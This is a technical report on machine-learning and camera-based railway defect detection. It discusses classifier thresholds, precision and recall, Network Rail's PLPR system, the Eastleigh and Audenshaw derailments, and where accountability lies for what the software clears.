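# Engineering judgement and accountability in AI-assisted railway defect detection

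## How railways find defects and who answers for the result

Railway defect detection is the search for conditions in track or trains that breach a maintenance limit or could lead to failure. For most of railway history, people did this with their own senses. *A review of computer vision for railways*, by Olivier, Guo and colleagues, describes how wheel-tappers struck each wheel with a hammer and judged from the sound whether it might be cracked. Today trains and trackside posts also carry cameras, lasers and other sensors, and software sorts what they record. Much of that software consists of classifiers, which assign an image or sensor record to a class such as "defective" or "sound", usually after learning from labelled examples.

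Railways want AI-assisted defect detection mainly to get staff off live track and to cut the cost of regular manual inspection. They also have many parts to inspect. Sleepers lie 0.6 to 0.7 metres apart, and each has two clips on each rail, so a single kilometre of track has about 6,000 clips to check. Once a defect is found, someone still has to decide whether trains may keep running over it, and someone has to answer for that decision if it proves wrong.

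### Defects in track and trains

Rails wear and crack. The US safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), describes in its *Track Inspector Rail Defect Reference Manual* (2015) how fine cracks called head checks open along the inner edge of the rail head, mostly on the outer rail of a curve. Some turn downwards and grow across the rail, which can break it. The number of broken rails on Britain's main-line network fell from 952 in 1998/99 to 95 in 2016/17, while traffic grew by roughly half, according to Network Rail's *Ultrasonic Rail Inspection* (2019).

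Fastenings hold the rails in place. Clips grip the rail, and on timber supports, screws hold down the metal baseplates that the clips sit in. Vibration loosens clips until they fall away, and repeated loading can snap screws. If enough fastenings fail close together, the rails spread. This happened on 6 September 2024 on a small bridge at Audenshaw, near Manchester, where the wheels of a loaded freight wagon dropped between the rails and nine wagons derailed.

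Geometry faults concern the position of the rails: their distance apart (gauge), their straightness (alignment), the difference in height between them (level) and the change in that difference over a short length (twist). On trains, common defects include flat spots on wheels, overheating axle bearings, missing bolts in the running gear and chipped contact strips on the pantograph, the arm that collects current from the overhead wire.

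### Five ways of looking

Railways still use the oldest method of finding defects, in which an inspector, a person qualified to inspect track or trains on site, walks the line. *Derailment of a freight train at Audenshaw, Greater Manchester* (2025), a report by Britain's independent accident investigator, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a moderately busy freight line where a supervisor had to inspect the track every 16 weeks and an engineer every two years. A person on foot can notice almost anything, including a blocked drain or a washed-out embankment that nobody had thought to list. But the inspection is only visual, and the inspectors at Audenshaw carried no tools for testing whether a screw was intact.

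Ultrasonic testing can detect cracks inside the rail. A probe sends pulses of sound into the steel, and cracks reflect them. The railway must test after a crack is large enough to detect but before the rail fails, so it needs to know how fast cracks grow. In 2019 Network Rail was testing about 64,000 miles of track a year with four trains running at up to 30 mph, alongside manual testing. Surface damage and heavy grease can hide a flaw, and a badly worn rail head bends the beam away from its expected path. When a test car operator doubts a result for one of these reasons, FRA's manual allows the operator to record the stretch as an invalid test rather than as free of defects.

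Geometry vehicles carry a track geometry measurement system (TGMS), which uses sensors to measure gauge, alignment, level and twist and compares the readings with fixed limits. The system measures close to a loaded wheel, so it can detect weak track that may look correct until a train presses on it. The accident digest *Derailment at Hopetown Junction, Darlington* (2026) recorded that a supervisor had noted no new faults six weeks before the January 2026 derailment. No measurement train covered the line, so nobody had a reading of the gauge under load.

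Railways inspect track with cameras under trains, which photograph the rails, clips and sleepers at speed. Network Rail calls its version Plain Line Pattern Recognition (PLPR). To inspect trains, railways use cameras on towers or gantries beside the line to photograph the roofs and sides as trains pass, and cameras and lasers at track level to record the wheels and underfloor equipment. Alif, Tucker and Hussain, in *Advances in computer vision for comprehensive railway engineering*, judge track inspection closest to large-scale adoption and consider that train inspection still needs refinement.

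### From recording to repair

Railways find and repair track faults in six steps: recording, detection (something here may be wrong), identification (a clip is missing), severity assessment (how bad it is and how soon it matters), decision (repair, slow the trains, close the line or wait) and repair. Automatic equipment records the data, and software commonly detects possible faults and proposes an identification. People usually carry out the remaining steps.

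Network Rail's track camera system sends possible defects to an office in Derby, where staff examine them, and the local track section managers are told about the confirmed ones (Network Rail, 2019). In this report, a candidate is an item that the software has flagged and that no person has yet confirmed or rejected. A reviewer is the qualified person who examines it. Network Rail calls its Derby staff inspectors, but they do a reviewer's job, working from images rather than at the trackside.

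The boundary between the software's role and the person's is unclear when assessing a defect's severity. For track geometry, the railway has already written down most of the assessment in a standard. On the class of track at Audenshaw, a gauge above 1,460 mm requires maintenance within 14 days, and a computer can look that up. The people who wrote the standard made that judgement in advance for every site.

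Once a track owner learns that a rail has one of the defects listed in the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Defective rails* (2014), a designated qualified person must decide whether the track may stay in use. A rule in the Federal Register (2014) gives the owner four hours to verify certain suspected defects, so that the test car can keep moving. For track geometry defects, FRA's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a proposed rule, would require action within one hour of the vehicle passing over the defect, or immediately if a qualified person analyses the data sooner. That person could reject a finding as false, but would have to explain why in a signed report.

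Human error can still affect software that makes decisions on board in real time, because people label the training images and choose which faults the system reports. Olivier and colleagues go too far when they argue that such software eliminates the probability of human error, and they note in the same review that labelling fasteners by hand is prone to mistakes.

The process can also fail after someone has found a fault. In August 2023 a supervisor at Audenshaw reported that screws on the bridge had "again sheared off". RAIB could not trace the work orders, so it could not establish which planned repairs had been carried out. Network Rail's *Derailment of freight train at Audenshaw* adds that staff had not reviewed the geometry traces in the way its standard required.

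### How the software reaches an output

To train an image classifier for rail clips, people label each clip in a large set of photographs as sound, broken or missing, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. In service, the software finds the part of each photograph where a clip should be and converts the pixels there into a score for each class, such as 0.83 for "missing". It then compares the score with a threshold that engineers have chosen. Clips that score above the threshold become candidates, and the rest become cleared items, which people normally don't look at. Older systems use hand-written rules about edges and brightness, or match each image against stored patterns, but they also sort clips into candidates and cleared items.

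A classifier cannot identify a fault outside its classes. It also does badly on faults with few training examples, and serious defects are rare. Olivier and colleagues report one attempt to make up for the shortage with artificial images of failed fasteners, but these differed from real failures, which made detection worse. Classifiers also make errors when conditions in use differ from those in training. Frej, Pawlik and Wilk-Jakubowski (2026), in *Machine Learning, Neural Networks, and Computer Vision in Addressing Railroad Accidents*, list weather, time of day and the particular line among the conditions that vary.

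An anomaly detector needs no pictures of defects because it trains only on images of equipment in good condition. In one common design, the software compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. After training on good clips, it rebuilds them well and unfamiliar objects poorly, and the difference between the original and rebuilt images becomes the score. Again, a threshold separates candidates from cleared items. The detector flags a candidate only as "unusual", so the reviewer has to identify what it is.

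A detector that learns to rebuild images of normal track flags whatever it rebuilds poorly, so harmless but unfamiliar things cause false alarms. De Donato (2023), in *Deep Learning for Railway Safety and Maintenance*, trained such a detector on images of clear track to find obstacles, and it flagged the shadow of a tree. The opposite error, a missed defect, is harder to notice. If a defect is common enough to have slipped into the "sound" training images, the detector will rebuild it accurately and pass it as sound.

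A fixed-limit system such as a TGMS involves no learning. The sensors take readings, calibration converts them into millimetres, and a program checks the figures against the limits, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Poor calibration will make the results wrong, but the larger weakness is that the system misses faults that affect nothing it measures or that change a measurement too little to cross the limit. Two Democratic members of Congress, Larsen and Titus (2025), wrote to the US Transportation Secretary that automated inspection identifies one type of defect and cannot look for 17 others that a human inspector can, including broken rails. Their claim fairly describes geometry systems, which FRA itself had called no substitute for visual inspection, but it is wrong about automated inspection in general, which also includes ultrasonic testing and track imaging.

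At Audenshaw, a camera system, a geometry system and human inspectors all missed the same failing screws. A measurement train crossed the bridge nine days before the derailment. Its camera software correctly reported missing clips, but Network Rail had not configured it to identify missing or displaced screws. The design gauge was 1,435 mm, but the gauge reached 1,451 to 1,454 mm in places, which was above the 1,450 mm alert limit and below the 1,460 mm at which the standard required maintenance. Inspectors on foot could see little sign of the failure because some broken screws sat so tightly in their holes that investigators later needed a spanner to remove them.

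RAIB's investigators examined the camera images by eye and found raised and missing screws, which an anomaly detector might have flagged. But RAIB doubted that reconfiguring the software would be a safe remedy, because it would report only screws that had already failed, and it would be very hard to predict how soon enough others would fail.

Different inspection methods can miss the same defect, so combining them can give less protection than it would if their failures were independent. In an earlier derailment at Eastleigh, RAIB (2021) found that fastenings had fractured below the surface of their concrete support, where visual inspection could not reveal the damage. The geometry measurements had shown no sign of deterioration either.

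### Counting the errors

Four words describe how well a detection system performs, and an invented example shows what they mean. Suppose software examines 100 rail clips, 10 of which are defective.

| | Flagged (candidates) | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 8 found | 2 misses | 10 |
| Sound | 12 false alarms | 78 correctly cleared | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A miss is a real defect that the system does not report, and a false alarm is a sound item that it reports as defective. Recall is the share of real defects found, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of candidates that are real defects, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. With a lower threshold, the system flags more clips. It might find a ninth defect but raise the number of false alarms from 12 to 27, which would increase recall to 90% and cut precision to 25%.

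Overall accuracy is a poor guide. The software in the table classifies 86 of the 100 clips correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would classify 90 correctly. Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A reviewer who checks the 20 candidates finds out how many are real, but the two defects the software missed are among the 80 clips that nobody examines. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects one of the eight real defects, the recall of the whole process drops to 70%.

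### Who decides and who answers

The duty holder is the railway company legally responsible for operating or maintaining the railway safely. For Britain's main-line track this is Network Rail; for a train it is normally the operator. The supplier develops or provides the inspection system or its classifier, and may be the only party that knows in detail how the software was trained. The duty holder's responsible engineer has the authority to decide what to do about a defect and answers for that decision. At Audenshaw the nearest equivalent was the track maintenance engineer, who managed the local track team and signed off its inspection reports. A responsible engineer may never see the original images, and depends on what the software has flagged and the reviewers have confirmed.

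Regulators are outside this line of command. In Britain, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) enforces health and safety law on the railways, while RAIB, a separate body, investigates accidents without assigning blame or liability. In the European Union, the EU Agency for Railways certifies train operators that work across borders, and a national safety authority in each country, such as Germany's Eisenbahn-Bundesamt, supervises the railways there. In the United States, Congress gave the Secretary of Transportation power to regulate "every area of railroad safety", and the Secretary has delegated it to FRA. FRA also inspects track with its own measurement cars, which cover more than 150,000 miles of track a year.

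## Choosing what the software may decide

The harm a missed defect can do depends largely on what the railway stops doing once the software is running. If an inspector still walks the line every fortnight, a broken clip that the software misses waits at most two weeks for a person to check it, but it may wait months if the railway has cancelled the walks. Railways can give the software four roles, described here from least to most authority.

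### Four roles

The software can be an extra check alongside a full human inspection. Inspectors work exactly as before, and the software adds its findings to theirs. Either may catch a defect that the other misses. This is the most cautious role for the software, and the most expensive, because it requires as many inspectors on the track as before.

The software can also rank items to set the order in which people review them. People still work through the whole list, so a low ranking only delays the discovery of a defect, provided that the team reaches it before the defect matters. If a busy team reaches only the top fifth, the software has in effect cleared the other four-fifths. In *Automation of infrastructure inspection & maintenance in Network Rail*, Evans, the company's Head of Track in 2021, set a goal that year for future systems to do the first analysis and ranking and for an operator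 to confirm the result.

When software acts as a filter, reviewers see only the candidates it selects, so they can remove a false alarm but can't recover a miss. Only a check outside the process can do that, such as an inspector who still walks the line or the next recording run. Norway's rail infrastructure owner, Bane NOR, plans to use a classifier in roughly this way. According to IBM Research's *How IBM built an AI model to discover railroad defects*, the model will mark defects in track photographs for engineers to view, once Bane NOR has finished checking it against images from 2024 and 2025.

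Finally, the software can replace a human inspection, wholly or in part. The US waiver of December 2025, covered in a later section, allows a partial replacement. An inspector who might have caught a defect the software missed now comes less often or not at all, so only the next recording run, or any less frequent inspections the railway has kept, can catch it. A system can be both a filter and a replacement, as Network Rail's track cameras are.

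### Series and parallel

The railway acts on a defect only if the software finds it and reviewers then confirm it, so defects can be missed at either stage. Suppose a stretch of track has 100 defects and the software finds 95. If reviewers correctly confirm 90% of those, the railway acts on 95 × 0.9 = 85.5 defects.

In a parallel arrangement, the software and a foot patrol examine the same track separately, and the railway acts on anything that either reports. A defect escapes only if both miss it. Suppose the patrol finds 80 of the 100 defects, and its errors are independent of the software's. It then misses 20% of the five defects that the software missed, which is one defect, so together they find 99.

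| Arrangement (invented figures) | Found if errors are independent | Found in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol alone | 80 | 80 |
| Software, then reviewers | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Software and patrol, each reporting directly | 99 | 95 |
| Software with reviewers, plus patrol | 97.1 | 85.5 |

Comparing 85.5 with 99 is a little unfair to the reviewers, who are there to remove false alarms. Without them, a maintenance team would have to visit every undamaged clip that the software flagged. The more realistic choice is between the second row and the last. Adding a patrol to the reviewed system cuts the misses from 14.5 to 2.9, if the errors are independent.

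The two methods' errors are rarely independent. At Audenshaw, cameras and inspectors both missed the problem with the screws, and mud over a clip hides it from both. If the patrol misses all the defects that the software and its reviewers missed, the total stays at 85.5. But a patroller can brush ballast off a buried clip, and might be good at finding exactly the defects that the camera misses. An engineer therefore can't work out the combined recall from the two separate figures, and has to find out which defects each method misses on the same track.

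Keeping the patrol also puts people next to moving trains, a risk that the table leaves out. Evans began his case for automation with track workers who had died at Margam in 2019, Roade in 2020 and Surbiton in 2021. On some track, finding two or three more defects may not justify that risk, and Network Rail decided that it did not on a large part of its network.

### Plain Line Pattern Recognition

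Network Rail's *The future of continuously-welded track inspection is here* (2012) introduced plain line pattern recognition (PLPR) as a way for staff to spend more time fixing faults than finding them. Plain line is track without switches or crossings. Network Rail said development took three years and included trials on the West Coast Main Line, but the regulator later said it took more than five.

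The first set of equipment went on the New Measurement Train, which records at up to 125 mph. The equipment included seven line-scan cameras, which build up a picture one thin strip at a time: two above the rail heads, one for the space between the rails, and one on each side of each rail. It also included four 3D cameras and two thermal cameras. Software matched the pictures against stored patterns, and an inspector on board analysed the results and sent reports to the maintenance teams.

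By February 2019 Network Rail had five trains with these cameras, taking a picture every 0.8 mm, or about 70,000 a second at full speed. The reviewers now worked in Derby, where the company had just opened a second office. ORR's *Technology Adoption Case Studies* (2022) reports that the work took 45 people, in shifts, day and night, and that Network Rail realised only after seven years that false alarms made up 13% of the workload. Some had got past the reviewers and sent inspectors to look for faults that weren't there. A research project then reduced the number of false alarms.

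ORR still considered PLPR one of the company's better introductions of new technology. The supplier had learned from difficult earlier projects. It developed the system with a small group of enthusiastic local users before approaching head office, and it already had a good relationship with the unions.

### Where PLPR replaces the patrol

The inspection that PLPR replaces is the basic visual inspection, the frequent walk by a patroller. Network Rail's *Management of Basic Visual Inspection* (2015) allowed the replacement only on continuously welded rail, where welds join the rails into long unbroken lengths, and only with named types of Pandrol clip. Patrollers kept everything else:

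- switches and crossings
- jointed track
- spring hoop clips, and any other fastening that the image software couldn't handle
- buffer stops
- adjustment switches, which let long rails expand and contract
- track that staff had painted white to protect it in hot weather

White paint is an unusual entry because it describes a condition rather than a type of track. The paint doesn't change the rail or clips themselves, but it presumably changes how they appear in the camera images. The standard also did not change the less frequent inspections by supervisors and engineers, or the special inspections after floods, extreme weather or an incident report.

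Network Rail reissued these rules in 2019 and 2021, but the published summaries of the later issues don't repeat the list, so the exclusions may have changed in detail. Evans wrote in 2021 that the company was adding the detection of missing or loose clamps at clamped rail joints. It was also preparing to store pictures of every set of switches the trains crossed, in the hope of reducing inspections on foot there too. RAIB's *Report 10/2025* (2025), its full investigation of the Audenshaw derailment, gives the most recent description of what PLPR reports. It lists missing or partly withdrawn clips, and defects in rails and welded joints. Evans's description of PLPR's scope as "a small number of failure modes" still seems fair.

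Coverage is harder to establish because the sources measure different things. In 2019 Network Rail reported that PLPR had replaced manual inspection on 8,500 miles of track and could reach 15,000. Evans wrote in 2021 that the trains ran over 75% of plain line. ORR found in 2022 that local maintenance units were using PLPR on 75% of the mileage where the trains ran regularly, and on less than 60% of the whole network. Evans's 75% measures the reach of the trains, and ORR's measures how willing the depots were to rely on them. Multiplying the two gives 56%, which roughly fits ORR's figure for the whole network.

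ORR's finding surprised every senior manager it spoke to at Network Rail. They had heard only good reports of PLPR and assumed that nearly everyone used it. Their mistake matters for safety as well as for the budget, because it leaves them wrong about how at least two in every five miles are inspected.

Network Rail doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. *Our delivery plan for Technical Authority* (Network Rail, 2026) lists wider automated inspection and more automatic identification of defects among the aims for 2024 to 2029, but gives no mileage for either. The New Measurement Train is still running, and it has covered more than two million miles since 2003, according to Network Rail's *Two million miles and counting*.

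### Eastleigh: a fault on excluded track

On 28 January 2020 a freight locomotive derailed at 12 mph on a set of points (switches) beside Eastleigh station. PLPR did not cover points, and patrollers had to walk the site at least every two weeks. According to records in RAIB's *Freight train derailment at Eastleigh, Hampshire* (2021), the patrollers met this requirement, and supervisors and engineers also inspected on time.

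None of them reported a fault with the fastenings. Nine in a row had failed by the end of the derailment. At least five, and probably six, had broken beforehand, about 30 mm below the concrete surface, and corrosion suggested that some had been broken for months. The clips and surrounding grout may have held the broken parts in place, so most of them looked sound.

The visible signs came very late. A camera on a passenger train that left 12 minutes before the derailment recorded three neighbouring fastenings missing, enough to require repair under Network Rail's standard. Two track workers who had come to inspect nearby joints also noticed the missing fastenings, but had to move clear of the freight train before they could look properly.

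A measurement train had crossed these points before the accident, but Network Rail had not programmed it to record them. RAIB thought the gauge under load had probably been getting worse, and a recording would have shown it. A supervisor had checked the gauge by hand six weeks earlier, but without the weight of a train on the rails.

Network Rail had seen this type of fastening break in 2015 and 2016. Its specialists blamed cracks in the concrete, and in 2016 the company told track staff to look for cracked bearers. Laboratory tests after the derailment found that the cracks were shallow and unlikely to have weakened the fastenings. A classifier trained on the 2016 advice might have found cracked concrete with excellent recall without helping to prevent this failure.

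### Audenshaw: a fault on included track

The September 2024 derailment happened on a bridge at Audenshaw, where PLPR had replaced the patrols. A train with the cameras crossed the bridge every four weeks. The rails there rested on long timbers running beneath them instead of on sleepers, and only two screws held each baseplate to the timber, where three or four are more common.

PLPR wasn't set up to check the screws, but it kept finding problems with the clips. In February and March 2024 it reported several missing in a row at the south end of the bridge, where the train later derailed. The April report no longer listed these clips as missing, so somebody had probably refitted them, although nobody recorded the work. At the north end, similar faults came back every month. Network Rail's rules require a section manager to look for the root cause of repeated defects, but RAIB found that nobody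 had followed up the broken screws, which staff had known about for years.

The remaining human inspections did little better. On 15 June 2024 a supervisor carried out the annual detailed inspection of the bridge and reported no broken screws. The supervisor also failed to note a bent steel strip, which had been there since 2020, and a restraint rod that had probably already broken.

A patrol would have given the railway another chance to find the failing screws before the derailment, though a late one. The PLPR pictures from 28 August showed raised and missing screws, which a patroller crossing the bridge in the next nine days could have seen. Under the 16-week rule, the next supervisor's inspection wasn't due until early October. People had found broken screws on the bridge in December 2020 and August 2023, but both times the track was already close to derailing a train. RAIB didn't blame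 the change to cameras, and concluded that neither automated nor manual inspection could reliably detect this type of failure.

That is a loss, but a railway shouldn't depend on such chances. The screws cracked below the top of the timber, so an inspector would have had to take them out to check them. They were also wearing out faster because freight traffic over the bridge had grown more than tenfold since 2015. RAIB estimated that a screw would last 20 to 40 years with one freight train a day, but only two to four years at the traffic levels just before the derailment. If nobody will inspect or regularly replace a part under repeated load, good practice is to design it so that it never fails from fatigue. Network Rail had no evidence that anyone had checked whether these screws would fail that way.

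### Testing the label "decision support"

Railways often describe inspection software as decision support, which suggests that a person makes the decisions. Evans used the phrase for a tool that lines up a year of track geometry traces so that an engineer can see how a fault is developing. The phrase fits that tool because the engineer sees and judges the traces.

PLPR fits the description only for its candidates, which people confirm or reject. The test for a cleared item is who will look at it next, and when. If the software flags 30 of the 6,000 clips on a kilometre of track (the 30 is an invented figure), people decide about those 30 and the software decides about the other 5,970. Where there is no patrol, the software's decision stands until the next run or the next supervisor's visit. The next run offers limited protection, because the same software may repeat a mistake about the same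 clip.

If nobody is due to look at a cleared item, a railway has delegated the decision to the software, even if it keeps the pictures. At Audenshaw the software's report gave nobody a reason to search the pictures for raised screws. A railway may have good reasons to delegate, but it has to defend the arrangement as delegation. A reviewer who never sees an item can't share responsibility for clearing it.

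### Writing the scope statement

A scope statement records where the railway may rely on the software, and for what. It needs to list the assets, defect types, conditions, exclusions, and the inspection that covers each exclusion. The example below uses an imaginary railway and invented figures.

| Part | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Assets | Continuously welded plain line on concrete sleepers with clip types A and B, on the listed sections, where the recording is complete |
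| Defect types | Missing or partly withdrawn clips; visible breaks in the rail head |
| Conditions | No more than 28 days since the last run; no snow, floodwater or paint over the clips; no more than 20 freight trains a day |
| Exclusions | Switches and crossings; jointed track; bridges with long timbers; all faults below the surface; drains and embankments |
| Cover for exclusions | Patrol every 14 days for switches, joints, drains and embankments; gauge measured under load every 28 days on switches and timber bridges; ultrasonic testing for cracks inside rails; screws on timber bridges replaced every two years |

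The assets should be the lengths of track that the equipment records, since at Eastleigh a measurement train crossed the points without recording them. The description must also cover more than the rail and the clip, because track with the right kind of both can still rest on timbers and screws that fail in their own way. The *Recommendation Status Report* (2026) sets out RAIB's recommendation after Audenshaw, which asked Network Rail to consider managing bridges with track on timbers more separately from plain line.

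The list of defect types should be based on what can derail a train, with a note of which ones the software can find. Suppliers tend to start with what the software can find. IBM Research explains that the Norwegian project limited its model to the types with the best training data. That is sensible engineering, but a defect that is rare, and so has few pictures, can still be dangerous. The wording needs checking too. IBM Research advertises ten kinds of defect, yet its own list has nine entries, and two of them, rail welds and insulated joints, are ordinary parts of the track. Where the software detects a sign of a defect rather than the defect itself, somebody should record the evidence linking the two, a requirement that the cracked concrete at Eastleigh would not have met.

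Conditions cover anything that could make the pictures unreadable or the interval too long. Traffic is one of these conditions because it affects how quickly parts wear out. A four-week interval that suits a screw with a life of 30 years may not suit one with a life of two years, and the pictures will not show that the traffic has changed.

The last part takes the most work because, when patrols stop, the railway has to list everything patrollers noticed without being asked, such as blocked drains, and assign it to someone else. It must also check that the inspection meant to cover a fault can find it. The patrols at Eastleigh inspected the excluded points on schedule but couldn't see the breaks.

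When no practical inspection is adequate, the railway can use what it knows about how the track is built. In urgent advice after Audenshaw, RAIB listed features that may indicate a higher risk of this failure, including hardwood timbers and baseplates with only two screws. An engineer can look for these in the asset records without visiting the bridge, if the records are right. Network Rail's register listed the hardwood timbers at Audenshaw as softwood.

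## Setting the threshold and deciding which findings a person sees

Once a railway has decided which assets and defects the software may handle, someone has to choose the threshold. Lowering it reduces misses but adds false alarms, and only a better classifier or clearer images can reduce both.

### The trade-off on a real line

*Deep Multi-task Learning for Railway Track Inspection* (2015) reports figures for 85 miles of track on the US Northeast Corridor, all on concrete sleepers. The researchers ran their classifier at two settings, which produced ten and two false alarms a mile.

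| Condition | Recall at 10 false alarms a mile | Recall at 2 false alarms a mile |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or missing fastener | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| Chipped sleeper | 93% | 90% |
| Crumbling sleeper | 89% | 82% |

The same stretch had 1,087 defective fasteners, or 0.13% of the total, according to *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (Gibert, Patel and Chellappa, 2015). If the recall figures held for all of them, the sensitive setting would miss one defect and raise 850 false alarms, while the strict setting would miss 35 and raise 170. Even at a minute per picture, a reviewer could check the extra 680 false alarms in under two days. The sensitive setting looks like the better choice on this line.

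The fastener figures apply only to clear track, because the researchers separately counted places where ballast or equipment hid more than half of the fastener. In cluttered images, Gibert and colleagues started with a recall of 95.4% at a similar false-alarm rate. They noticed that when a sound fastener scored badly, its neighbours usually did too, because the same dirt or lighting affected them all. A fixed threshold therefore produced bursts of false alarms on some stretches and few on others.

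They adjusted each score using the scores of about 100 surrounding images, so that the false-alarm rate stayed near 0.1% everywhere. Recall in clutter rose to 99.3%. An engineer would want to test such a method on long runs of failed fasteners before relying on it. The cameras at Audenshaw reported several missing clips in a row, and a run like that could make failure look normal for the area.

### When defects are rare

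Precision depends on recall, on the false-alarm rate (the share of sound items that the software flags) and on the defect frequency (the share of all items that are defective):

precision = (recall × frequency) ÷ (recall × frequency + false-alarm rate × (1 − frequency))

The numerator is the share of all items that are both defective and flagged. The denominator adds to this the share that are sound but flagged. Suppose a railway photographs one million fastenings and 100 are defective, a frequency of 0.0001.

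| Setting (invented figures) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Defects found | Candidates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 1% | 95 | about 10,100 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 85% | 0.1% | 85 | about 1,085 | 7.8% |

The sensitive setting finds ten more defects and adds about 9,000 candidates, or 900 for each extra defect. At 20 seconds a picture, reviewing them takes 50 hours. That time is easier to justify if the extra defects are broken rails than if they are missing clips, which are a minor maintenance matter when each has sound clips on both sides.

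In the first row, the software has a false-alarm rate of 1%, but 99% of the candidates are false alarms, so a buyer needs to ask which percentage a supplier is quoting. Precision also varies with the track. On an older line with 1,000 defects per million fastenings, the same software at the sensitive setting would have a precision of 8.7%. A fall in precision can be a good sign if it means that the maintenance team has repaired most of the defects.

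Engineers can establish the false-alarm rate fairly easily because sound items are plentiful. For industrial inspection in general, *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives a minimum of 299 sound examples to support a claimed rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among the 299. If more than 1% of all sound items scored above that threshold, the chance of drawing 299 that didn't would be less than 5%. By the same formula, a claim of 0.1% requires 2,995 examples. The examples have to be representative and effectively independent, and 299 neighbouring clips from one muddy mile would fail both conditions.

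### Who may choose

The formula doesn't determine whether to accept five misses or fifteen. The responsible engineer should set the threshold, because that engineer, unlike the supplier or the manager of the review team, answers for a defect left in the track. The supplier knows how recall changes with the threshold, and the manager knows how many candidates the team can examine in a shift. In a national system such as PLPR, one setting affects every local engineer, so whoever is in charge of the track standard should make the decision.

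A simple rule can help with the choice. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives one for software that reads financial documents. Review is worth its cost when

chance that the software is wrong > chance of an error after review + (cost of review ÷ loss from an error)

No single threshold suits every kind of defect, because whether a score justifies a review depends on how much a miss would cost. In an invented example, a cleared clip has a 0.1% chance of being defective, and a £1 review reduces the chance of a missed defect to 0.01%. If a miss would cost £10,000, the expected loss is £10 without a review and £2 with one, so someone should review the clip. If a miss would cost only £500, the expected loss is 50p without a review and £1.05 with one, so the review isn't justified.

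The rule fits railways imperfectly because it weighs each error separately. One missing clip usually matters little, but a fourth in a row may let the rails spread, so the seriousness of a missed defect depends on the state of the neighbouring clips. The rule is still useful because it requires the engineer to write down how serious a miss would be before anyone discusses the size of the review team.

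### The rail clamp filter

Network Rail added a second classifier to PLPR to cut the number of false alarms, and ORR's *Technology Adoption in Network Rail* (2023) gives the main public account of it. PLPR's existing software was producing more than 130,000 suspected cases of rail clamp damage a year. Nearly half were false alarms caused by debris. (ORR didn't define a rail clamp, and its 2022 review used "clips" and "clamps" in what looks like the same sense.)

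Omnicom, then part of Balfour Beatty, worked with Network Rail on a deep-learning model to sort suspected cases before they reached a reviewer. Development, testing and introduction took eleven months, and by June 2023 the filter had been in routine use for more than 18 months. Network Rail's reviewers helped validate it. The reported reduction in false alarms was 95–98%, compared with a hoped-for 85%. The company cut the number of examiners by six.

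The 2022 ORR review had put false alarms at 13% of the PLPR workload. That figure and "nearly half" could both be right if clamps made up about a quarter of the work and caused almost all the false alarms.

On ORR's figures, about 65,000 suspected cases a year were real and 65,000 were false. Removing 95–98% of the false cases leaves 1,300 to 3,250 of them, which raises precision from about 50% to at least 95% if the filter keeps all the real cases. ORR reported that the trial sustained "the accuracy of detection levels", but gave no miss rate. If the filter removed a hypothetical 0.5% of the real cases, about 325 damaged clamps a year would not be shown to a person.

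A loss of that size would be hard to notice because the filter would still sort about 97% of the suspected cases correctly, while the older software was right about only half of them. ORR added that the routes, the regional teams who receive the reports, "got the same results", but a route would hardly notice one missing report in 200.

ORR's account of the filter is based on an interview with Network Rail's head of delivery for data collection. The review presents the interview as the end user's view, but that department provides the service, and local track engineers use it. ORR also described the supplier's contract as performance-based but did not say how performance was measured. If Network Rail paid only for the removal of false alarms, the supplier had little financial reason to make sure the filter kept real defects.

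None of this is evidence that the filter discards real defects. Telling debris from damage may be easy for a modern classifier, and the reviewers who validated the filter may well have examined what it removed. Network Rail could settle the question by checking a sample of the removed cases and publishing the result, but it doesn't appear to have published such a check or any newer figures for the filter.

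The companies and trains involved have been changing since. In May 2025 the trade magazine RAIL (2025) reported that Network Rail considered its monitoring fleet "outdated, unpredictable, and ready for retirement". Hitachi Rail completed its purchase of Omnicom that August (Hitachi, 2025). Later that month Network Rail invited bids to replace the fleet with a service worth an estimated £1.5 billion, and it expects to choose a supplier in March 2027.

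Under the new contract, the supplier will own the equipment and deliver 18 kinds of data, including "automated track inspection". Network Rail's tender notice, *Infrastructure Monitoring Core Service* (2025), lists fault detection as an optional stage of processing. Its performance measures include punctuality, completeness, data quality and user satisfaction, but it doesn't mention the share of defects found. The full contract documents may be more specific, but if they aren't, a supplier could meet every target in the notice with a threshold that misses too many defects.

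### What a score of 0.9 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the clips it scores at 0.9 for "missing", nine in ten should be missing. Engineers check this by grouping labelled items by score and counting the correct answers in each group. Many classifiers fail the check because training optimizes them to separate the classes and may not make their scores work as probabilities.

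Some classifiers give confidence scores that are too low for how often they are right. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system for industrial surface defects that sent any item scoring below 0.90 to a person, which meant 237 of the 270 test items (88%). The classifier was right about all 223 items that scored between 0.60 and 0.90, and both of its errors were among the 14 that scored below 0.60. With a threshold of 0.60, a person would have checked only those 14 items and still seen both errors. Two errors are too few to justify lowering the threshold, though, and an engineer would have to test the change on new images.

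Overconfidence is more dangerous, and *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) identifies it as a weakness of deep learning in surface inspection. On railways, one cause is that defects are much more common in the training pictures than on the track. The training pictures for the Northeast Corridor classifier included 747 broken or missing fasteners and 1,069 good ones, so 41% were defective, compared with 0.13% on the track. That classifier's scores weren't probabilities, but if another classifier were perfectly calibrated on the same mixture, a score of 0.9 would mean less than a 2% chance of a defect on the real line. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true defect frequency.

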